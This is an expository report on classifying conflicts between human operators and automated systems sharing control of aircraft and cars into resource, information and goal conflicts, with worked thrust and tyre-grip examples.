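# Conflicts between a human operator and an automated system sharing control: a taxonomy

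## Two agents controlling one machine

An aircraft in a climb usually has two controllers. The pilot chooses an altitude and a rate of climb, and the autopilot carries out the choice. The autopilot can also change the climb by itself, for instance when the aircraft nears its maximum speed. Most of the time the two act towards the same result, but occasionally one acts to make the aircraft climb while the other acts to keep it level. Automation researchers call this a human–machine conflict. The same kind of conflict can occur between a driver and a system that steers the car, or between a person on the ground and the software on board an uncrewed helicopter.

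Aviation researchers study these conflicts because they often precede accidents. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) describe how a crew can lose an airworthy aircraft by persisting with a minor conflict, even while alarms sound and a more direct way to fly the aircraft is available. They sort conflicts by cause. In a resource conflict, the human and the machine have independent goals, but there isn't enough of something both need, such as engine thrust. In an information conflict, their goals are compatible but they act on different information, as when one of them has the altitude wrong. In a goal conflict, the goals themselves contradict each other.

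### Why an autopilot counts as an agent

In this literature, an agent is a human or a machine that can decide and act on the physical system. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, use the example of carrying a table to show when a machine shares control. Two people carrying a table share control of it. If a small wagon replaces one of them, the wagon bears part of the load but controls nothing. If the wagon senses the room and steers the table clear of obstacles, the person and the wagon share control.

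An autopilot is like the wagon that steers. *What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2012) calls it an agent because it can make some mode changes without the pilot's prior consent, and sometimes despite the pilot's actions.

A mode is a setting that gives the automation a particular task, such as holding an altitude. Pizziol and colleagues use the example of the MD-88, a twin-engine airliner whose autopilot goes through several modes in an ordinary climb. The pilot first enters a target altitude, which also arms the capture function, so that the autopilot will level the aircraft off near the target. The pilot then chooses how to climb. In vertical-speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a constant number of feet per minute. In indicated-airspeed mode, it keeps a constant airspeed and the rate of climb varies. Shortly before the target, the autopilot switches itself to altitude-capture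 mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and at the target it switches itself to altitude-hold mode.

The autopilot switches to capture and to hold without anyone pressing a button. The pilot normally wants both changes, having selected that altitude, but the autopilot determines when they happen. A pilot who turns a knob just as a change happens may be instructing an autopilot that has already switched modes.

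The MD-88 example shows changes made without the pilot's consent at the time. The autopilot that Pizziol and colleagues designed for their flight simulator, using logic from several modern systems, better illustrates a change that goes against what the pilot has just done. The pilot uses one knob to set a target altitude, such as 6,000 feet, and another to set a vertical speed, such as 2,000 feet per minute up or down. Pushing the vertical-speed knob makes the aircraft fly level. However, if the aircraft is level and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot starts a climb of 1,000 feet per minute, because raising the nose slows the aircraft. A pilot who pushed the knob to stay level is now climbing. If the pilot enters contradictory settings, with a target altitude above the aircraft and a downward vertical speed, the autopilot levels off, which matches neither setting.

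A machine counts as an agent here if it can alter the state of the system it shares with a person, so even a thermostat that lights a boiler would qualify. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that assess a situation and make their own decisions. They class a cruise missile as merely automatic because people made all its choices before launch. An autopilot that follows fixed rules looks automatic in much the same sense, but it still counts as an agent in a study of conflicts because it can alter the state of the aircraft. Its "goal" can simply be the state to which its present mode is taking the aircraft.

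Engineers understand the autopilot much better than the pilot, and grouping the two together hides this difference. They can write down an autopilot's rules state by state and work out what it will do next. As Pizziol and colleagues admit, no comparable model exists of how a human operator decides. The human is also the agent that designers can control least. Yet according to Tessier and Dehais, designers tend to treat the operator as an infallible last resort.

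### What the operator knows about the machine

To work with an autopilot, a pilot has to know what it is doing. Tessier and Dehais use the term situation awareness for the operator's knowledge of what the machine can do, its current state and the states it may enter next. Other writers also include the surroundings, such as traffic, weather or the road ahead. Knowledge of future states is easy to overlook. A pilot who knows that the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, but not that the capture function has failed to arm, will wrongly predict what the aircraft will do in the next minute.

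In Pizziol and colleagues' simulator, the pilot could read the active modes along the top of the primary flight display, the main screen for speed, altitude and attitude. The display helps only if the pilot looks at it and understands it. If the autopilot changes mode while the pilot is busy with the radio, the pilot may believe for some time that the old mode is still active, and will act on that mistaken belief.

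Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so Pizziol and colleagues use a substitute they call "objective situation awareness". They assume that pilots are aware of their own actions on the autopilot. When the autopilot makes a change by itself, the pilot's recorded awareness changes only if the system sent a signal and the pilot perceived it. They also assume that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic and what the signals mean. This avoids guesswork about the pilot's mind, but a pilot who sees the signal and misreads it counts as fully informed.

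### Acting together and taking turns

In their work on undersea robots in the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished sharing control, where the human and computer are active at the same time, from trading control, where they take turns.

The steering wheel is the standard example of a human and a machine acting at the same time. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes two techniques. In one, the automation applies a force to the wheel, so that the driver can feel what it is doing and push back. In the other, a computer blends the driver's steering command with its own and sends the result to the vehicle. Flemisch and colleagues cite a car design in which the driver's share of control is about 80 per cent in one setting, about 20 per cent in another and zero in a third. The driver and the car can also split the task, so that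 the driver steers and the car controls the speed.

Aviation is the best-known case of control by turns, though pilot and autopilot take turns only at the hands-on flying. In Pizziol and colleagues' simulator, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot before flying by hand. While the autopilot is flying, the pilot still changes its target altitude and vertical speed, and the autopilot still changes its own modes, so both act on the flight's guidance during the same minutes. Flemisch and colleagues allow for this by dividing a task into layers, from the moment-to-moment movement of the vehicle up to route planning. Human and machine may take turns on one layer and act together on another.

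Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "shared control". Abbink and colleagues counted 348 publications with the phrase in one engineering database for 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016, many of which did not define it. Their own definition requires the human and machine to interact at the same time, which excludes control by turns. That is too narrow for the study of conflicts, since much goes wrong around the handover. Shared control here means any arrangement in which a human and a machine both act on one system, at the same time or by turns. Whether one may take control from the other is a separate question of authority, which is an agent's right to control a resource to the detriment of another agent.

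Handovers are difficult mainly because the driver has to regain situation awareness. Flemisch and colleagues report that when a driver takes over from an automated car, most of the delay comes from working out what is happening around the car, rather than from moving hands and feet back to the controls. They argue that a driver whose hands have stayed on the wheel while the automation also steers can respond sooner, because the driver never fully left the task. This is plausible, but Abbink and colleagues, who hold the same view, concede that solid evidence is missing because researchers have mostly compared this kind of steering with manual driving. The driver and the automation can also still conflict when they share the wheel, by pushing it in opposite directions at the same time. Abbink and colleagues therefore ask designers to model the machine's actions on human behaviour and to give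 the human time to influence them.

### Two other meanings of "conflict"

In air traffic control, "conflict" has a different and older meaning. Two aircraft are in conflict when their paths will bring them too close together, even if the pilot and autopilot of each aircraft agree perfectly. People also use the word for a quarrel or difference of opinion between human crew members. In *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (2005), Dehais, Goudou and colleagues name conflict between crew and system separately from conflict between pilot and co-pilot, although they report that both disrupt a crew's thinking.

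The Toulouse researchers did not always distinguish the meanings of "conflict". *Modélisation des conflits dans l'activité de pilotage*, Dehais's doctoral presentation (2004), groups four accidents together, although three of them are conflicts among people. In the first, a crew received contradictory orders. In the second, the pilot and controller expected turns in opposite directions after take-off. In the third, a crew meant to land while the controller meant to prevent the landing. In the fourth, two crews each understood that they could enter the same runway.

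The collision of a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 in July 2002 involved a conflict in more than one sense. The two aircraft were on converging paths, which air traffic controllers call a conflict. The Tupolev's collision-avoidance system also advised the crew to climb, while the controller on the ground ordered them to descend. Dehais classed this as a conflict between human and machine. It is a borderline case because the system only advised the crew, whereas an autopilot moves the aircraft itself.

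### From software agents to pilots

The classification began outside aviation, in research on multi-agent systems, where several programs or robots, each with its own information and goals, act in a common environment and sometimes get in each other's way. Catherine Tessier and Laurent Chaudron, both of the French aerospace research centre ONERA, organised a workshop on such conflicts, "Going Further with Agents Conflicts: Definitions and Roles in Agents Evolution". It took place in Orlando on 18 July 1999, at the national conference of AAAI, the American association for artificial intelligence. Only one of the nine papers in the workshop's AAAI technical report, *Agents’ Conflicts*, has human–computer interaction in its title.

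Chaudron and Tessier summarized the discussion in AAAI's *Workshop Reports* (2000). Agents can be in conflict only if they are in the same context. Conflict is often mutual but can be one-sided, and agents can learn from a conflict only if they are aware of it. The points about one-sidedness and awareness apply rather well to a cockpit, because an ordinary autopilot cannot detect that the pilot expected something else.

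Tessier, Chaudron and Müller (2000) then gathered ten chapters on how conflicts among agents arise and how agents can cope with them in the book *Conflicting Agents*. According to its summary, agents may have conflicting beliefs or goals, or may have to share limited resources. The three later classes are already recognisable in that list. Marshall (2003), in a review also titled *Conflicting Agents*, found that the collection lacked cohesion but shared a tendency to treat conflict as a force that drives innovation and is not always destructive.

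Little of that optimism carried over to aviation, where Dehais presented conflict as a precursor of accidents. In *GHOST* (2003), Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron objected that multi-agent research equates conflict with formal inconsistency and assumes that one can identify what each agent knows. Neither suits a cockpit, where data are uncertain, human behaviour is hard to predict, and crews fly safely through many small inconsistencies. They therefore reconstructed what a pilot was doing from flight data recorded every second, and counted an inconsistency as a conflict only if it mattered to the mission or to safety. In their simulator flights, the conflict was between the pilot's plan and the facts of the flight, such as fog over the runway where the pilot intended to land, and not yet between the pilot and the machine.

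Researchers at ONERA and at ISAE, the aerospace engineering school in Toulouse where Dehais worked, began to treat the machine as an agent when they turned to autopilots and uncrewed vehicles. An operator on the ground cannot feel what the vehicle is doing, and the radio link may lag or fail, so the vehicle must be able to make some decisions without the operator. ONERA's experimental helicopter Ressac had five piloting modes, from fully automated flight to direct manual control by a safety pilot, who could cut the automation off with a switch.

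Pizziol and colleagues set out the three classes at a workshop on the rights and duties of autonomous agents in Montpellier in August 2012, and Sergio Pizziol developed the subject in his 2013 thesis at ISAE, *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems*. The 2012 paper bases the class of differing information on a chapter by Tessier and others in *Conflicting Agents*. It credits contradictory goals to Su and Mylopoulos's 2006 work on how organisations and their information systems change together, and cites both sources for scarce resources.

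## What counts as a conflict, and how the three classes are told apart

According to Pizziol and colleagues, two actions conflict when one tends to take the system that both agents control to a state Sa and the other tends to take it to a different state Sb. The definition uses "tends" because the system can only be in one state at a time and may end up in neither. For example, if a driver pushes the steering wheel to the left while the car's automation pushes it equally hard to the right, the car goes straight.

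Conflicting actions are incoherent for the system as a whole, although each may fit the plan of the agent that performs it. For example, the simulator's autopilot may climb to lose speed when the aircraft is near its maximum, even though the pilot has just chosen to fly level, perhaps to avoid traffic above. Each response is sensible, but the aircraft can't do both. Checking only the autopilot or only the pilot would reveal nothing wrong.

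### Differences that matter

Incoherent actions are often harmless, so Pizziol and colleagues call them a conflict only when the actions or their consequences matter. Dehais and colleagues had already used this test in 2003, quoting Steve Easterbrook's 1991 definition of a conflict as "simply a difference that matters."

Their worked example is a landing at Francazal, an airfield near Toulouse. The pilot's plan included wing flaps at setting 2 and good visibility, but the flight data showed flaps at setting 3 and poor visibility. The researchers' program found two inconsistencies but only one conflict. The poor visibility was a conflict because the researchers had marked good visibility as crucial for that landing. The flap setting was not, because pilots can land with the flaps at 3, although it is less advisable.

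Dehais states this test formally in his doctoral presentation. He writes each belief or aim as a triple (A, K, T), where A is the agent, K is a set of properties and T is the period to which they apply. Two triples (A, K, T) and (A′, K′, T′) are incoherent if T and T′ overlap and the properties in K and K′ cannot all be satisfied. A list, Kc, holds the properties that are crucial at that moment. Incoherent triples form a conflict if at least one of them shares a property with this list (K ∩ Kc ≠ ∅). The set of triples must also be minimal, containing only those needed to produce the contradiction.

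Dehais applies the test to the Crossair flight that left Zurich in January 2000, on which the crew turned right when the controller wanted a left turn. "Turn right" and "do not turn right" cannot both hold, and "do not turn right" is on the crucial list, so the pair is a conflict. The crew also had to monitor their instruments and the controller had to watch other aircraft, but these aims are not part of the conflict because they play no part in the contradiction. In his thesis, Dehais suggests that the same misunderstanding would probably have had no consequences in daylight during the cruise. It happened at night, just after take-off, and the aircraft crashed in a field.

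The same two actions can be a conflict on one flight and a minor inconsistency on another, so someone has to decide beforehand what matters. In their 2014 simulator study, Pizziol and colleagues set a numerical threshold. They told pilots to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The minimum separation was 500 feet, so they tolerated a climb of up to 100 feet and counted anything more as an unsolved conflict. But they recorded the conflict as starting when the autopilot switched from level flight to a climb, before the two aircraft were too close. In practice, they used the threshold to judge how a conflict ended, not whether there was one.

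A poor design is not in itself a conflict. Pizziol and colleagues list three designs that accident analysts have criticised: an autopilot that changes mode by itself, one that ignores a pilot's command, and one that responds to a single command with further changes the pilot did not ask for. They note that none of these designs always leads to a conflict.

### Opposed actions or blocked goals

Tessier and Dehais (2012) define conflict by goals instead of actions. In their account, a conflict exists whenever at least one agent cannot reach its goals. Agent X conflicts with agent Y when one of Y's goals stops X from reaching one of its own.

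Dehais had used nearly the same definition in his thesis, but required the blocked goal to be important. Important goals were those tied to a social duty such as arriving on time, an obligation such as a law or procedure, survival, or an agent's need to be rational. Tessier and Dehais leave this condition out, so their definition, taken literally, covers even the blocking of a trivial goal.

The two definitions usually agree, but not always. Suppose a car with automated steering reaches roadworks where workers have painted a temporary yellow line and left the old white one visible. The driver and the automation both aim to keep the car in its lane, but the automation follows the white line and steers left, while the driver follows the yellow line and steers right. This is a conflict on Pizziol and colleagues' definition, because the two agents' actions take the car to different places. It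 is hard to find a conflict on Tessier and Dehais's definition, because the agents share the goal of staying in the lane, and the automation's having that goal doesn't prevent the driver from achieving it. They steer differently because the automation is wrong about where the lane is.

Treating "follow the white line" as a goal of its own would preserve the goal definition but eliminate information conflicts as a separate class, because an analyst could then rewrite any false belief as a goal.

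A conflict can also exist under the goal definition when no actions are opposed. Tessier and Dehais describe an agent with a guaranteed hold on a resource, which shuts the other agent out even while the holder isn't using it. The excluded agent may be unable to reach its goal although the holder is doing nothing, so there are no two actions to compare. The goal definition also allows a conflict to be one-sided, since Y's goal may block X's while Y fully achieves its own, whereas opposed actions are always mutual.

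Dehais's thesis goes further and allows a conflict within a single agent. One of his cases is a fighter pilot who had to refuel in flight before relieving a patrol that was short of fuel. Turbulence made refuelling difficult, and the pilot rushed at the tanker, made a wrong manoeuvre and had to eject. Dehais calls this an internal conflict because the pilot could not achieve his goals in that weather. The term may well describe the pilot's state of mind, but no second agent was acting on the aircraft.

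For pilots and autopilots, a definition of conflict based on opposed actions is better than one based on goals, because flight recorders capture many of the actions, whereas researchers have to infer a pilot's goals. The definition based on actions also covers information conflicts, and both real incidents that Pizziol and colleagues analysed in 2012 were information conflicts.

A monitoring system can look for the results of a conflict without defining what a conflict is. One method for detecting piloting conflicts between a crew and an autopilot, listed by the European Patent Office with a French filing from 2008, checks whether navigation values get closer to the desired ones within a set time. If they don't, it calculates where at least one value is heading and can sound an alarm. This is practical, but the check alone couldn't distinguish a conflict from a strong wind or a jammed control,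 either of which might also keep the aircraft from its desired path.

### The three classes

The table sets the three classes side by side, with Pizziol and colleagues' own names and examples.

| Class | Name in the sources | Goals | Source of the clash | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource conflict | Physical | Independent | A resource that can run out, or that the agents cannot share | A climb and a turn together need more thrust than the engines can give. |
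| Information conflict | Knowledge, or epistemic | Compatible | Different information about how to reach the goals | Both agents want to be at 5,000 feet, but one puts the aircraft at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000. |
| Goal conflict | Logical | Contradictory | The goals themselves | From 4,000 feet, one agent wants to climb to 6,000 and the other to descend to 2,000. |

"Information" here includes beliefs, knowledge, procedures and opinions, so two agents who follow different versions of a checklist could have an information conflict even if they agree on every instrument reading. Pizziol and colleagues also require the agents to differ on "at least two relevant pieces of information", which is puzzling because their example involves a single quantity, altitude. They may be counting each agent's estimate as a separate piece.

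The classes are useful mainly because each calls for a different remedy. Agents in a resource conflict need a better way to share the resource. Agents in a goal conflict need a trade-off, and for this Pizziol and colleagues refer to game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. In an information conflict, the designer can make the agents decide together or have one inform the other. Other researchers divide the subject differently. *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy*, for example, starts from "dissonance", a conflict between bodies of knowledge.

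### A procedure for sorting conflicts

Pizziol and colleagues give definitions and examples, but no procedure for assigning a new case to a class. The three questions below are this report's interpretation of their definitions.

1. Would the clash vanish if both agents had the same information? If so, it is an information conflict.
2. If not, can both goals hold at once? If they can't, it is a goal conflict.
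3. If they can, which resource is short? A shortage makes it a resource conflict.

At the roadworks, the clash ends once the automation also treats the yellow line as the edge of the lane, so this is an information conflict. Suppose instead that both agents follow the yellow line, but the driver wants to leave at the next exit while the automation is set to stay on the motorway. Even if each has full information about the other's goal, the clash remains because the car cannot both leave and stay. This is a goal conflict.

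Suppose instead that roadworks have narrowed the lane, with a lorry on one side and a barrier on the other. The driver steers to keep a metre from the lorry, and the automation steers to keep a metre from the barrier. Both could keep that distance on a wider road, so the scarce resource is the width of the lane.

In the narrow lane, the two goals can't both hold at once. The question about goals therefore has to be whether both could hold if nothing were scarce. Otherwise, every resource conflict would count as a goal conflict. Pizziol and colleagues make much the same distinction, describing the goals in a resource conflict as independent of each other but incompatible because of the resources they require.

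The question about information can be misleading in a similar way. A driver who learns that the exit is closed may no longer want to take it, and the conflict then disappears even though it was about goals. The analyst therefore has to hold the goals fixed and change only what the agents know about how to reach them.

Identifying the goals is harder. If the driver's goal is to take the exit, the dispute with the automation is a goal conflict. If the driver and the automation both aim to get the driver home quickly, they merely have different information about the best route. The definitions don't determine which description is correct. An autopilot's goal can be read from its mode, but a human has no such setting and can often describe one intention in several ways.

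### Where the definitions come under strain

In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Pizziol and colleagues count physical objects, information, tasks and goals all as "resources". Taken literally, this definition makes every conflict a resource conflict. Agents who disagree about the altitude lack a resource, namely a correct reading, and agents with different target altitudes are competing for a single goal. Their 2014 paper makes the problem worse, because it describes flight guidance as a resource that the pilot and autopilot share and may take from each other, and nearly every conflict between a pilot and an autopilot involves flight guidance.

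The three classes remain distinct if a resource conflict requires a shortage, not just a resource that both agents use. When an aircraft lacks the thrust to climb and turn as both agents wish, the conflict is over a resource, because more thrust would resolve it. When one agent wants to fly at 2,000 feet and the other at 6,000, the conflict is not over a resource, because the aircraft could not fly at both altitudes at once even with a second altitude selector. Information differs from thrust because one agent can receive it without the other losing it.

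However, the means of delivering information can be limited. The cockpit in the 2014 simulator could not sound two alarms at once, so the overspeed alarm suppressed the one that would have announced the autopilot's disconnection. The pilot and autopilot were not competing for the loudspeaker, so a conflict that followed from the missing warning would still be an information conflict.

Dehais's thesis also blurs the boundary between resource conflicts and goal conflicts. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi had separated conflicts over resources from conflicts between inconsistent goals or beliefs. Dehais replied that a resource conflict is a special case of contradictory goals. Two drivers who want the same parking space have contradictory goals, given that the space holds only one car. This argument is logically sound, and it suggests that the boundary is mainly a practical one.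 A second parking space would satisfy both drivers, but no extra resource would allow a car to both leave the motorway and stay on it.

Pizziol and colleagues call the goals in a goal conflict logically contradictory but also "not necessarily incompatible", because a conflict may arise from an agent's inability to accept a trade-off. They probably mean that the goals contradict each other as stated but leave room for a compromise. If one agent's goal is 6,000 feet and the other's is 2,000, both might accept 4,000. In his thesis, Dehais again draws on Castelfranchi and adds that agents can compromise only over goals that they can achieve by degrees or in parts. They can compromise over altitude, for example, but not over whether to touch down on a runway.

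A conflict is classed as a goal conflict if the two goals can't both be achieved in full, even if the agents could compromise. The possibility of compromise affects how they might resolve the conflict. An autopilot with fixed rules can't make a trade-off that its designers did not provide for, so the pilot generally has to compromise.

Two agents can also agree while both are wrong. In an early simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues with ten pilots, one pilot flew to the fifth waypoint on his route, convinced that he could refuel there. The refuelling area was at the sixth, and he had a cockpit map he could consult. When the fuel level did not rise, he thought he had missed the waypoint and kept turning back to it until he ran out of fuel. The researchers called this a conflict because they were comparing his flight with the mission plan. If an autopilot had been steering him to the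 fifth waypoint as instructed, both agents would have been taking the aircraft to the same state. The aircraft would still have run out of fuel, but under the 2012 definition the two agents would not have been in conflict.

The sorting procedure tests whether the operator and the automation have the same information, not whether that information is correct. If a faulty sensor supplies both the pilot's display and the autopilot, the pilot and the autopilot may never conflict, and a system that checked only for conflicts would miss the danger.

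A conflict can also exist without the agents noticing it. Castelfranchi required them to know that their goals were contradictory, and called anything else only a potential conflict. That is too strict for a cockpit, because it would exclude some of the conflicts that most need attention. When the autopilot began its unexpected climb in the 2014 study, seven of the nine pilots who faced it failed to notice, according to the table of results (the paper's abstract gives eight).

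An agent that has failed is the hardest case to classify. Pizziol and colleagues allow for an agent whose actions do not fit its own plan because of a technical failure or a human error. Sometimes the problem can be diagnosed and corrected within that agent. Otherwise, its behaviour is likely to create a conflict with the other agent. Suppose a fault makes the autopilot push the nose down while the pilot tries to hold it up. The actions are opposed and the difference matters, so this is a conflict. But shared information would not stop the fault, the autopilot may have the same target altitude as the pilot, and no resource is short. The three questions therefore leave the case unclassified. It seems better to record it as a failure that caused a conflict than to assign it to one of the three classes.

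A failure and an information conflict can look the same to a pilot. Later in the 2014 study, the autopilot levelled off during a descent, as its rules required. Only one pilot said afterwards that he had understood why. The others reported that the autopilot had failed.

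## Conflicts over limited resources

A resource conflict requires a shortage, which can arise in different ways. Pizziol and colleagues (2012) describe the resource as "depletable or not shareable", but in their example, two agents want more thrust than the engines can produce. Thrust fits neither description, because engines produce it continuously, so it does not run down as fuel does, and the two agents share it.

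### Stocks, capacities and single-user controls

Spacecraft planners have a more careful list of the ways resources run short. *Using ASPEN to Automate EO-1 Activity Planning*, by Sherwood, Govindjee and colleagues, describes software from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California that schedules the daily work of EO-1, an Earth-imaging satellite. To avoid allocating the same resource twice, the software has to represent how each one runs short.

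Some resources, such as fuel or the charge in a robot's failing battery, are stocks, which fall as agents use them. Sherwood and colleagues also count the satellite's data recorder as one. It holds about 40 gigabits and an image takes up about 19, so after two images the satellite has to send some data to the ground before it can store a third. Agents can clash over a stock even when they act at different times, because one agent's heavy use in the morning leaves less for the other in the afternoon.

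Other resources are capacities, which are limited at each moment but don't run down. The satellite's solar panels can power several instruments at once, up to a maximum, and an instrument that switches off frees its share immediately. Thrust and tyre grip are capacities too.

A single-user resource, such as a star tracker or a dedicated processor, can serve only one activity at a time. Control of a vehicle can be such a resource, and a dispute over it is about authority. Sherwood and colleagues add a variant that is available only at certain times, such as a radio link that needs a ground station in view.

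How the agents can handle a shortage depends on the type of resource. They can take turns using a capacity or a single-user control and lose only time, but taking turns with a stock doesn't help if the first agent empties it.

### Climbing and turning on the same thrust

In an example from Pizziol and colleagues, one agent's goal is to climb and another's is to turn. They give no numbers, but the standard formulas for steady flight show how thrust becomes insufficient for both.

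An aircraft climbs on the thrust left over after overcoming drag:

climb rate = V(T − D)/W

Here V is the speed, T the thrust, D the drag and W the weight. To turn, the aircraft banks, which tilts the lift of its wings to one side. The wings then have to produce more lift than in straight flight, because only part of it still acts upwards. The ratio of lift to weight is the load factor, n:

n = 1/cos(bank)

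turn rate = g tan(bank)/V

The extra lift has a cost. Part of an aircraft's drag, called induced drag, is a by-product of lift and grows with n².

Suppose an aircraft weighs 600 kilonewtons (a mass of about 61 tonnes), flies at 100 metres per second and has a maximum thrust of 70 kilonewtons. With the wings level, it has 15 kilonewtons of induced drag and 25 of other drag. At full thrust, it performs as follows.

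| Bank | Load factor | Turn rate | Drag | Climb rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 40 kN | 5.0 m/s |
| 30° | 1.15 | 3.2° per second | 45 kN | 4.2 m/s |
| 45° | 1.41 | 5.6° per second | 55 kN | 2.5 m/s |
| 60° | 2.00 | 9.7° per second | 85 kN | −2.5 m/s |

At about 55 degrees of bank, the aircraft can only just hold its altitude, and at 60 degrees it descends even with its engines at full power. If one agent seeks a climb of 5 metres per second and another seeks a turn of 5.6 degrees per second, the aircraft can do either but not both at once.

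Gentle turns reduce the climb rate only slightly. For this aircraft, the climb rate in metres per second is 5 − 2.5 tan²(bank), so doubling the turn rate quadruples the loss. Airliners rarely bank beyond about 30 degrees in normal flight, where the loss is less than a fifth of the wings-level climb rate. The conflict becomes serious when thrust is short. If the engines could produce only 50 kilonewtons, the aircraft would climb at 1.7 metres per second with its wings level, and a 30-degree bank would halve that.

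The agent that turns the aircraft uses up thrust by increasing the drag, without having to touch the throttle. No agent takes over the resource here, although Pizziol and colleagues write that agents in this class of conflict do so pre-emptively. A rule about who may move the throttle would not prevent this conflict.

The formulas also assume a constant speed. In practice, an aircraft can keep up a climb for a while by slowing down. To climb at 5 metres per second in a 45-degree bank, this aircraft would need 85 kilonewtons of thrust. With only 70, it would initially slow by about a quarter of a metre per second every second. For the first half-minute, both agents might appear to be meeting their goals while the aircraft approached a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. A 45-degree bank also raises the stalling speed by about a fifth.

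In their example, Pizziol and colleagues put the second agent in charge of "longitudinal" control but have it request a turn. Longitudinal control normally concerns pitch and speed, so they probably meant "lateral". The example works on either reading. Even with the wings level, the aircraft's 30 kilonewtons of spare thrust can produce a climb of 5 metres per second or an acceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared, but not both.

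### Braking and steering on the same tyres

Such conflicts can still occur when the task is split so that the driver steers and the car controls its own speed, because the same four tyres have to slow the car and turn it. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) calls this split "partitioning".

Vehicle engineers commonly approximate the limit of a tyre's grip with a "friction circle":

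√(braking² + cornering²) ≤ μg

Braking and cornering are measured as accelerations, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. When μ is 0.8, the limit is about 7.8 metres per second squared. The table shows how much cornering remains at different levels of braking, and how far a car at 100 km/h travels while it moves 2 metres sideways. The distances leave out the car's delay in responding to the steering wheel.

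| Braking | Left for cornering | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 m/s² | 20 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² | 20 m |
| 6 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² | 22 m |
| 7.5 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 30 m |

As with the turning aircraft, the demands interfere much with each other only when they are extreme. Suppose an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead and the driver has to move 2 metres sideways to miss it. Braking alone cannot prevent the collision, because the car needs 49 metres to stop. The driver can steer around the obstacle, even if the automation brakes at 6 metres per second squared. But if the automation brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car has moved only 1.3 metres sideways when it reaches the obstacle, and it hits it at about 72 km/h.

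Emergency systems that act at the last moment tend towards the extreme end of the table. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues calculated the last points at which a compact car could avoid an obstacle by full braking or by an emergency lane change. They allowed up to 10 metres per second squared for either manoeuvre, about the limit of grip on a good dry road. At 60 km/h, with a stationary car ahead, braking had to begin 18.2 metres away and steering 16.8 metres away. In the 1.4 metres between those points, only steering could still prevent the collision. However, Esquer and colleagues treated the manoeuvres separately. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, the driver's swerve doesn't have the grip that the 16.8-metre figure assumes.

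Whether this is purely a resource conflict is debatable, but the shortage of grip explains it better than a lack of information does. With twice the grip, the driver could swerve while the automation braked hard, and neither would need information about the other's plan. The driver and the automation have the same goal of avoiding the obstacle, and the automation could brake less if it could predict that the driver was about to swerve. However, that information would only help them divide the available grip, not increase it.

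### How often such conflicts happen

The clash on the road occurs only if the driver swerves, and many drivers don't. According to earlier research cited in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, drivers often prefer braking, sometimes even where steering might work better. The same research suggests that they are more likely to swerve when a collision is less than 1.8 seconds away, or more than 2.2. In Esquer and colleagues' 60 km/h case, the last moment to brake is about 1.1 seconds before the collision. An emergency brake that activates that late does so when the driver is relatively likely to swerve.

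Drivers also react differently when the car has been driving itself. In *Driver brake vs. steer response to sudden forward collision scenario*, 48 volunteers met a sudden obstacle in a simulator. Those driving manually were more likely to steer rather than brake than those in either of two automated modes. This suggests that the clash between the driver's steering and the car's braking is more likely when an emergency brake intervenes during manual driving than when the car brakes while driving itself.

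A test-track study put 36 drivers in a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by an experimenter hidden in the back seat. When a cardboard box appeared on the road, the car either braked or swerved. The research centre Safe-D reports that the drivers generally did not intervene, and those who did intervened safely. This is reassuring about drivers' reactions, but the test put little strain on the tyres. *Do you trust me?*, the journal article on the study, reports that the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, began to brake roughly 78 metres from the box and stopped about 9 metres short of it. Its average deceleration was therefore only 2.9 metres per second squared, which on an ordinary dry road leaves most of the grip for steering.

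None of these results shows how often a swerve fails because automatic braking has used up the tyres' grip. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) note in *Looking for an out* that experiments on collision avoidance have concentrated on how quickly drivers respond, which may partly explain the gap. They designed their own simulator study to examine which manoeuvre drivers choose and how they carry it out.

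Documented resource conflicts are rare in the aviation research too. The thrust example is hypothetical, and no shortage caused the two real incidents in the 2012 paper or the three situations in Pizziol and colleagues' 2014 simulator study. Resource conflicts may be underreported, because an investigator could easily record one as a loss of speed or a skid without asking whether two agents were drawing on the same thrust or grip.

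### Dividing the resource

Pizziol and colleagues don't say how agents should share a scarce resource. The simplest method, already used in cars, is a priority rule that decides in advance which agent gets it. Transport Canada's *Automatic emergency steering* explains that a driver can override the automatic steering by turning the wheel. Emergency brakes can instead give the system priority over the driver. Bundeswehr University Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System* describes a test in which someone suddenly throws a cube-shaped object in front of the car while instruments record the driver's pedal use, steering and eye movements. After such trials, designers required drivers to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car would drive on. Otherwise, if the driver's foot had stayed on the accelerator, the car could shoot forward as soon as the brake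 released.

These rules allocate a control, but the scarce resource may be something else. A driver who takes over the steering can turn the car very little if the automation keeps braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. Strict priority is also wasteful. If the agent that wants to climb always wins, the aircraft in the earlier example climbs at 5 metres per second and never turns, although it could turn at 3.2 degrees per second by giving up less than 1 metre per second of climb. A fixed rule will also sometimes favour the wrong agent, for instance by protecting the climb when another aircraft is directly ahead and only a turn would avoid it.

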